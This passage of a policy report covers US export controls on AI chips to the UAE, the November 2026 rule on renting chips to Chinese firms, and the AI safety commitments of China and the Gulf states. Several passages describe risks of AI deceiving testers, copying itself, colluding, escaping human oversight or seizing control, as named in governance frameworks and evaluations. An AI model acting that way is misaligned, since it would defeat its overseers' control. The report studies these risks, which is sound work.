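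The grid connection could support 40 times as much computing as the chips Humain has lined up. Securing power first is sensible, since power takes a long time to arrange and chips lose value while idle. But Humain still has to find the money and customers for the rest. Its 84 megawatts would be just over 1% of the 6.6 gigawatts it eventually wants.

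## July to December 2026: licence-free chips for the UAE and new limits on renting chips to China

In July 2026 the US government let the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence. In November it began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The July change left US officials without some of the information they would need to enforce the November rule in the UAE.

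### The July rule

On 10 July, BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to A:5. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS was by then enforcing the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips only in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Leaving D:4 would therefore have freed all buyers in the UAE except such companies from the requirement. BIS instead kept enforcing the requirement in the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers.

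The last column of the table shows who can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exemption for military items and sensitive civilian goods such as thermal cameras.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud arm, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
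| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No |
| Everyone else | Licence, unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the exemption is conditional, although press reports had described chips as licence-free for the whole country. Any other company can ask for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

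G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. They have this deadline because BIS expects them to make that change. Just Security mentions a reported Emirati promise that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in the Iran war, the UAE's export controls and its investment in the United States. It valued Emirati direct investment at over $1 trillion, which appears to be the 2025 pledge rather than money already spent. BIS expected the new exemptions to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and estimated the paperwork savings at $950. Even 50 applications could involve many chips, because a single licence could cover thousands.

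### What went with the licences

Licences had let Washington attach conditions to each shipment. The November 2025 approval came with unpublished security and reporting requirements. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the Trump administration was applying, deal by deal, many of the same controls and customer checks that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed on everyone. Licence conditions do not apply to approved buyers that need no licence.

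An analysis in Just Security argued that Washington had given away far too much. It said G42 could now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the earlier security conditions. Limits on Chinese customers also ended, because Washington had imposed them through licences that no longer applied. American officials would know less about Gulf data centres and have less authority over them, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. The analysis found no new security commitments from the UAE in return, and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia.

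They also noted that the rule favoured a company whose chairman had financial ties to the president's family. The Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, led by Elizabeth Warren, had raised the same concern about earlier decisions. The July rule was a bigger favour than most of those. The war and the stalled construction of Emirati data centres gave the administration other reasons to act.

Neither government published the conditions, so it is hard to say how much protection was lost. Much of the daily checking may continue if G42 keeps running the compliance system that BIS had approved. But G42 would be doing so largely by choice, and BIS would need another way to make the company hand over its records.

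The expiry date gives BIS some of its leverage back, because American officials could refuse to renew G42's approval if it hasn't satisfied them by April 2027. Refusing renewal is a cruder tool than licensing, which let officials hold back the next batch of chips while they investigated a problem with the last one. By April G42 could also have many more chips on site, if it can get and power them, though for now construction limits the company more than the law does.

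Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Humain still needs licences for its chips, so American officials can attach conditions to each Saudi order. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will seek the UAE's terms and that Washington probably cannot keep favouring one partner. If they succeed, most of the region's large AI projects will no longer need chip licences.

### Why renting was legal

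In January 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer who needed a licence to buy even one H100 could therefore rent a thousand of them in Malaysia without a licence, because the chips stayed there and only data moved.

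The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the industry about renting chips to China in October 2023, then did little for three years. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers, BIS (2026) wrote that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". A cloud company with Chinese tenants could reasonably have taken that as permission to carry on.

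By then Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had become the best-known test of the policy. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the chip controls. The case became a political problem for Nvidia in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive.

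BIS released its remote access rule within days. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since officials had been discussing such a rule for years. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

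BIS had help writing the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement before. It suggests that people close to the president wanted the rule more than BIS did, or wanted it sooner. "Super intelligence" in the BIS title means AI, a new term that an executive order had told agencies to use.

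### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a condition to the export of chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP.

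In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and an exporter cannot avoid it by deliberately not asking. BIS also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers and any Chinese owner who controls a customer indirectly.

Linked data centres count together. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't split a large Chinese contract among connected buildings and treat each part as a small contract. It is less clear whether different Chinese customers also count together. BIS's summary refers to access for "an entity", which could mean each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster describes one total for each site or linked group, which is stricter for an operator with many small Chinese customers.

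The condition also applies after the sale, because American rules treat a new use for an item as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same country. An operator that buys chips for Emirati banks needs a licence before later renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, even if the developer had no part in the original purchase. The operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts.

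Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that continue without one. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, and operators could dispute them by citing the opinions of 2009 and 2014 and the guidance of May 2026. But most operators will want more Nvidia chips, so they have good reason to apply anyway.

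BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. This exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an operator may know that ByteDance has rented 5,000 chips for recommendations without being able to tell what they are calculating.

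The new control appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without anyone exporting them. However, American officials have much more legal power over an operator in Virginia than over one in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. If a government tolerates evasion, BIS may restrict imports from that country, demand more licences or downgrade the country's status.

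This reverses the positions of the Gulf and South-East Asia. Until July, companies in Abu Dhabi needed licences for their chips, while companies in Singapore generally needed them only if they had a Chinese parent. From 19 November, Singapore's own cloud companies need licences and G42 does not. If G42 becomes an American company, it could presumably also use the American exemption in the five countries, which would give it an advantage over local competitors there.

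BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips. A factory normally has to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Without this change, a Chinese designer could have an AI processor made abroad by describing it as a chip that isn't controlled, and would not need to rent Nvidia's chips.

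### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s.

The same calculation gives 200 chips for the GB300, which has a TPP of about 60,000. Those chips would fill less than three of Nvidia's standard racks and, at 2.9 kilowatts each, would need about 580 kilowatts.

The threshold is also less than half of the small-order allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That allowance was for companies outside China buying chips, so a lower limit for Chinese tenants is not surprising. The table compares the threshold with some clusters that Chinese and Gulf companies have used or planned.

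| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, used to train V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, in H100-equivalents | 1.3 billion | 107 |
| 35,000 GB300s, as approved for G42 in 2025 | 2.1 billion | 175 |
| 50,000 GB300s, enough to train Kimi K3 in five days | 3.0 billion | 250 |
| Stargate UAE at 1 gigawatt, about 350,000 GB300s | 21 billion | 1,750 |

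A developer below the threshold could not train a leading model of late 2026 quickly enough to be useful. Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3's final training run works out to 250,000 chip-days, which would take 1,250 days, or more than three years, on 200 GB300s.

Older models are another matter. On 758 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, DeepSeek's training run for V3 would last

2,788,000 ÷ 758 = about 3,680 hours,

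or five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing in one place, without a licence, to train a model that surprised the world at the start of 2025. It can also run experiments or train a finished model further. The threshold is a ceiling on how many chips the company uses at once, and it can go on using them for as long as it likes.

A company could also rent just under the threshold from several unconnected operators. That would not help much with one large training run, because the company would have to connect the sites, which might make them "linked". It would help with running a finished model, and ten such contracts would provide the equivalent of 7,500 H100s. The rule therefore restricts training more effectively than inference, even though BIS gave both as reasons for it.

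The threshold could still affect a large trade. By the low estimate, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s from American cloud providers, enough to fill almost 900 data centres up to the limit. Nobody knows how much of that capacity is outside the United States or how much runs recommender systems. If operators submit the licence applications due by February, BIS should have a better estimate than any so far.

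### Whether the November rule applies in the UAE

On paper, the new control in the November rule applies even to approved buyers in the UAE. It is section 744.24 of the export regulations, one of the end-use controls in part 744, and under the July rule a UAE buyer's approval "does not overcome" those controls. The November rule also covers data centres "wherever located", and its account of the new control makes no exception for A:5 countries.

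G42 can therefore import GB300s without a licence for its own use or for Emirati customers. If Nvidia knows that G42 will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba, the sale needs a licence. If G42 decides to do so only after the sale, G42 needs the licence. The same rules apply to Microsoft and Oracle in Abu Dhabi. The 5-gigawatt campus is planned to be spread across the country, but Chinese customers would not get a separate allowance at each site if G42 connected the sites as one system.

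The November rule therefore restores some, but probably not all, of the protection that the July article in Just Security said the UAE had escaped. When the article appeared, no general American rule against such rentals existed. The old licences could have forbidden Chinese tenants altogether, or required particular security measures for the building and its staff. Now an approved operator can serve Chinese customers up to the threshold without permission, and can apply to serve more.

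Because the rule depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered, it might not cover a Dubai company set up by Chinese engineers with Emirati investors and no Chinese parent, even if that company did most of its work for a developer in Beijing. The phrase "direct or indirect access" should cover the company if it simply passes the computing on. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the company trains a model itself and sells the result.

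### Who would notice a breach

The operator is the most likely to know, because it sees who pays, where connections come from and how many chips each customer uses. A tenant slightly above the threshold would be easy to miss, since 200 GB300s are only about 0.06% of a 1-gigawatt data centre. A frontier training run would be much harder to miss, because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips for days or weeks. Even then, the operator might be wrong about who was behind the tenant.

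Catching the breaches that matter most therefore depends heavily on whether the operator wants to find them and is willing to report them. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the machines, and both have a lot to lose in Washington. At sites where G42 runs its own chips, American officials depend more on G42 for this. G42 has a strong reason to behave well before its approval comes up in April 2027. After that, its incentives will depend on whether BIS keeps the approval temporary.

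Exporters can see much less. Nvidia can question a buyer before a sale, but it generally can't see who rents the chips a year later. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities. But the officer would need customer contracts and usage logs to find a prohibited customer, and the July rule did not require approved companies to submit either.

BIS lets an American company receive chips in Malaysia without a licence only if the exporter reports the shipment. The July rule has no similar condition for licence-free chips in the UAE. BIS could add one when it reconsiders G42's status, and could ask for both the number of chips delivered and the number each Chinese-owned customer uses. These reports would restore much of the lost information without bringing back a licence for every order.

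Without such reports, officials would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and journalists. The Megaspeed case is discouraging because the rule changed about a year after press reports and an official investigation began. Even if officials found a breach, the UAE might reasonably doubt that Washington would downgrade the whole country or put G42 on the Entity List over a single tenant.

### The end of the control on model weights

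The November rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced closed models. BIS had never enforced that control, so its removal will change little for developers right away. But the control had been in the regulations since January 2025, and a later administration could have begun enforcing it, whereas any new control would now require a new rule.

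For the Gulf, the change removes the only American rule written to address Aschenbrenner's worry about theft and seizure. An American developer can now decide for itself whether a site in Abu Dhabi is safe enough to hold its model weights, subject to the general controls on dangerous uses and users. It has a strong commercial reason to be careful, because stolen weights would let a competitor run its best model. But if the thief used the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, some of the harm would fall on others.

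The resulting policy is lopsided. BIS now requires a licence before a foreign data centre can rent the equivalent of 759 H100s to a Chinese developer, but it has no licensing system designed for the models that American companies train on hundreds of thousands of chips. Export controls would have been an awkward way to protect model weights anyway, because someone stealing them would not apply for a licence. Good security at the data centre matters more, and the Diffusion Rule did at least make it a legal condition for the most capable models.

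### The bills in Congress

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the November rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would closely scrutinise how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China.

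The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, soon after Trump offered China the H200. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping those chips has made the bill less urgent, but the company could resume sales under the same policy. The bill covers sales to hostile countries, so it would do little about G42's exemption.

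The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. This would help to find a server that someone had moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, but it would not detect a customer in Shenzhen using the server remotely. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, which would slow the growth of Huawei's chip output.

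The bill closest to the November rule is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would bring remote access under export law, so that BIS could regulate the rental directly instead of through a condition on the chip. That would give the policy a firmer basis if a cloud company challenged the rule in court, and make it harder for a later administration to return to the 2009 view. Any of these bills not passed by both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

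## 2023 to 2026: what China and the Gulf states have agreed to on AI safety

China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have all accepted in writing that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm, but their binding rules mostly cover other things, such as censorship, personal data and network security. Where developers in these countries have duties about how to test a model or whom to warn if it turns out to be dangerous, those duties come from agreements between governments, national law and companies' own promises. American export rules affect who can buy or rent a chip, but they don't set such duties.

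### What governments accepted at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries, including China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, along with the European Union. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do what people wanted.

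The declaration's promises are vague. Governments "resolve" to identify shared risks, support research and write their own policies, which may differ with "national circumstances". They encourage developers to be open about dangerous capabilities in whatever way suits the context. The declaration has no deadlines or inspections and does not mention military use, so a government could honour it without changing any laws. Its main use is diplomatic, since negotiators can hold Beijing, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to their acceptance of loss of control over AI as a proper subject for talks between states.

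The Gulf states went a little further than China at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and from the European Union agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight by copying itself. China took part in the summit but did not sign this statement.

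### Which companies kept the Seoul promise

In Seoul, sixteen companies made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE and Zhipu from China, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how it measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

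The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot or Huawei as signatories. It lists no Saudi developer either, though Humain did not exist until a year later. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

G42 published its framework on time, but Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute apparently did not publish one. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, had twelve companies on its list of those with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes G42 but not the other two. Four more companies had joined the commitments since Seoul, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, neither of which is on the list. Some of these companies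 may have internal procedures that METR could not count, but no Chinese signatory had met the commitment to publish, which was the part outsiders could check.

The Technology Innovation Institute signed, but its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, repeated in Seoul that it would keep publishing its models. METR points out that safeguards on how people use a model work only while the developer keeps the weights private, so the institute has to find any dangerous ability before release. Its Falcon models have probably been too weak for this to matter much. The problem is more serious for Moonshot and other Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

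### What Chinese law requires

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, companies had filed 346 services. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

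The measures exempt research and any system that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. This is a significant gap for frontier AI, because a developer with a model that was very good at AI research would probably use it for its own work before selling it.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explained how companies should test a service before filing it. They need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

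Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination, false advertising and violations of privacy or copyright. A model can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 sampled questions, which might be tolerable for biased job advice but would be alarming for instructions on making nerve gas. TC260 asked developers to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to its use for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these.

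Two later laws affect AI developers indirectly. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The theft of a model's weights could qualify, but a model deceiving its testers would not, unless it also damaged a network or leaked data. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI directly and directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not give developers detailed duties on frontier risks.

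Still, unlike either Gulf state, China has a regulator that reviews AI services before the public can use them, and every large Chinese developer has submitted test results to it. Beijing could add tests for weapons knowledge or self-copying without creating a new agency, but it would need different experts and would have to extend the filing rule to models that developers use only internally.

### China's voluntary texts on weapons and loss of control

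Chinese experts and officials have written about catastrophic risks in some detail, but mostly in documents that do not bind companies. The table lists the main texts.

| Text | Date | Binding | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | No specific test | No |
| TC260's basic security requirements | February 2024 | In practice, for filing | Asks developers to pay attention | Asks developers to pay attention |
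| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies' AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | No | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | No | Yes, with thresholds | Yes, with thresholds |

TC260 also wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also gave more attention to open-weight models and to the danger that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is only advisory for developers for now, but TC260 has close ties to the regulator, so parts of it may well become standards or law.

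In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, so the document covers several leading developers missing from the Seoul list. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. The commitments omit the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a promise to define an intolerable level of risk and stop development if it is reached.

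The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework defines a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" as a level of risk that a developer should not accept. Researchers from the laboratory used it to test a range of recent Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-copying, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

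In those July 2025 results, no model had reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. Fifteen months after the study, Moonshot was worried enough about hacking to change how it trained its best model.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

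Moonshot made the model fail twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a competitive market. But the model is still about two and a half times as successful as its predecessor, so in one release Moonshot added far more hacking ability than it removed. Much of that ability probably comes from general programming skill, which no developer would want to remove.

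Removing material before training made sense for a model that Moonshot intended to publish. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away fairly easily. Restoring knowledge the model never learned is harder, though a skilled group with its own collection of hacking material could try. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and has since had no way to monitor or block people who run the model on their own machines.

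None of the Chinese rules above required Moonshot to do this, and the company had not signed the Seoul commitments. The episode is therefore some evidence that Chinese developers take misuse seriously for their own reasons. It also shows how much depends on one company's judgement, since nobody had told Moonshot what score would be too high to publish. Many people would consider 81% too high.

### G42's framework

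G42 has the most developed safety policy of any company in the Gulf. It wrote the policy with METR and the French non-profit SaferAI. According to G42's website, the company evaluates a model for dangerous abilities throughout its life. If the model reaches a threshold, G42 has to strengthen the safeguards on how people use it and the protection of its weights.

The framework has two thresholds, which METR quotes:

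- For biology, a model reaches the threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory experience to develop a biological weapon, or help to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.
- For cyberattacks, it does so if it could automate powerful operations in a way that could cause critical damage.

G42's safeguards on use have four levels. At level 2, G42 monitors the model in real time and filters prompts. At level 3, it adds adversarial testing and releases the model in stages. Security also has four levels. Level 1 is for models with so few dangerous abilities that G42 might publish them. Level 3 should protect the weights from determined, state-backed thieves. G42 describes level 4 in almost the same words, so it is unclear what level 4 adds. RAND found in 2024 that developers could not yet stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, which suggests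 that security levels 3 and 4 are more goals than descriptions of existing security.

METR looks for nine elements in these policies, including conditions for halting development and a schedule for evaluations. G42's policy has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies of the other six companies on the list, including Amazon and xAI, each lack at least one. This is a good result for G42, but METR helped write the policy it was assessing, and it recorded only whether each element was present, not whether it was strong.

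G42's list of dangers is also short, and G42 names autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. Several American developers also watch for models that can automate AI research, which could make AI development too fast for anyone to supervise. G42's framework therefore does not currently cover the risk of losing control of AI, which the UAE's government acknowledged at Bletchley.

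G42's own staff apply the framework. According to the company's press release, its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the head of responsible AI and the general counsel, Martin Edelman. Edelman also joined the board of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's company. G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. These could make up for some of the board's lack of independence if outsiders get to see the results.

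G42's own models are well behind the frontier and may never come near the thresholds in its safety framework. G42 wrote the framework for models that it develops and deploys itself, but the more capable models in its data centres will belong to customers such as OpenAI and would be subject to those customers' own safety policies. G42's new chips also no longer come with American licence conditions.

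### Gulf laws and charters

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general law on frontier AI. In 2024 the UAE published a non-binding charter with 12 principles for developing and using AI, including safety, privacy, human oversight and peaceful coexistence with AI. One of the country's few binding rules on AI applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws. Since 2023, companies there have had extra duties when an autonomous system processes personal data.

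Saudi Arabia has taken a similar approach. SDAIA, its data and AI authority, has published voluntary ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI. The kingdom's data protection law, by contrast, requires companies to report harmful leaks of personal data to SDAIA within 72 hours. It would cover the theft of a model only if personal data was taken with it.

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data centres in the kingdom under another country's law, somewhat like embassies. This would reassure a developer that feared Saudi officials might demand its model weights. But it would also make Saudi Arabia responsible for even less of what happened in those data centres, and the developer's home country would have to supervise a site thousands of kilometres away.

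No state body in the UAE or Saudi Arabia is known to test frontier models for dangerous abilities or to require reports when one behaves in unintended ways. Creating such a body would be awkward because the governments would be supervising themselves. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the Abu Dhabi council that sets AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain and heads the government that SDAIA answers to. A regulator could get information quickly, since the people who run the companies also run the state, but it would find it much harder to stop a project that the ruler wanted.

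Some foreign developers in the Gulf must report incidents to governments elsewhere. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. If an OpenAI model caused such an incident at Stargate UAE, the company might have to report it to California but not to the UAE.

### The safety institutes and the United Nations

Several governments set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit to test frontier models and develop better tests. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not among them. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and described its work as measurement and evaluation,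 which is closer to what its members do together.

In February 2025, China created a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government research academy. The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese organization to talk to, and its members have good technical researchers. But it has no known power to demand access to a model, so it could not run a test that DeepSeek or Moonshot refused.

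The Gulf states' absence from the network may matter because its members compare methods and run joint exercises, and Gulf researchers have little experience of testing frontier models. If the UAE comes to host a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it will have good reason to want people who can judge a model's risks without relying on OpenAI. Saudi Arabia did join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of more than 40 countries hosted by the OECD, through SDAIA. Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future* describes joining as part of the kingdom's effort to influence AI standards. The partnership shares research and policy ideas but does not carry out inspections.

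All three countries belong to the United Nations. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. Member states approved its experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

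A shared scientific account would help governments that do not trust each other's experts. But the panel cannot make a developer hand over a model or report an accident. Member states also limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses, which excludes some of the systems that most worry rival governments.

### China's world AI organisation

China has put more effort into its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives its purpose as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi Jinping called the organisation an important milestone in the history of AI, and UN secretary-general António Guterres called it a "natural development"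 of a plan Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the 37 WAICO members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy that signed in July. Iran's ambassador added his country on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ten days earlier, Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. The UAE had also just received licence-free access to American chips. Either fact could explain why Abu Dhabi stayed out, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has linked its decision to them, and any country can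 still join.

The organisation will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists the organisation's priorities as providing training and technology to developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. Safety is one of its stated goals, but none of these priorities would require a member to test a model or report an incident. Most members are far from building a frontier model. SESEC raises the possibility that they will adopt Chinese standards, as many countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme did with other technology.

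That could still help safety if China wrote serious tests for dangerous abilities into its standards, because WAICO could spread them to dozens of countries that Western institutes hardly reach. But China would first have to adopt such tests at home. WAICO is also still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to do so.

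### The G20, Trump and Xi, and the Manchester Compact

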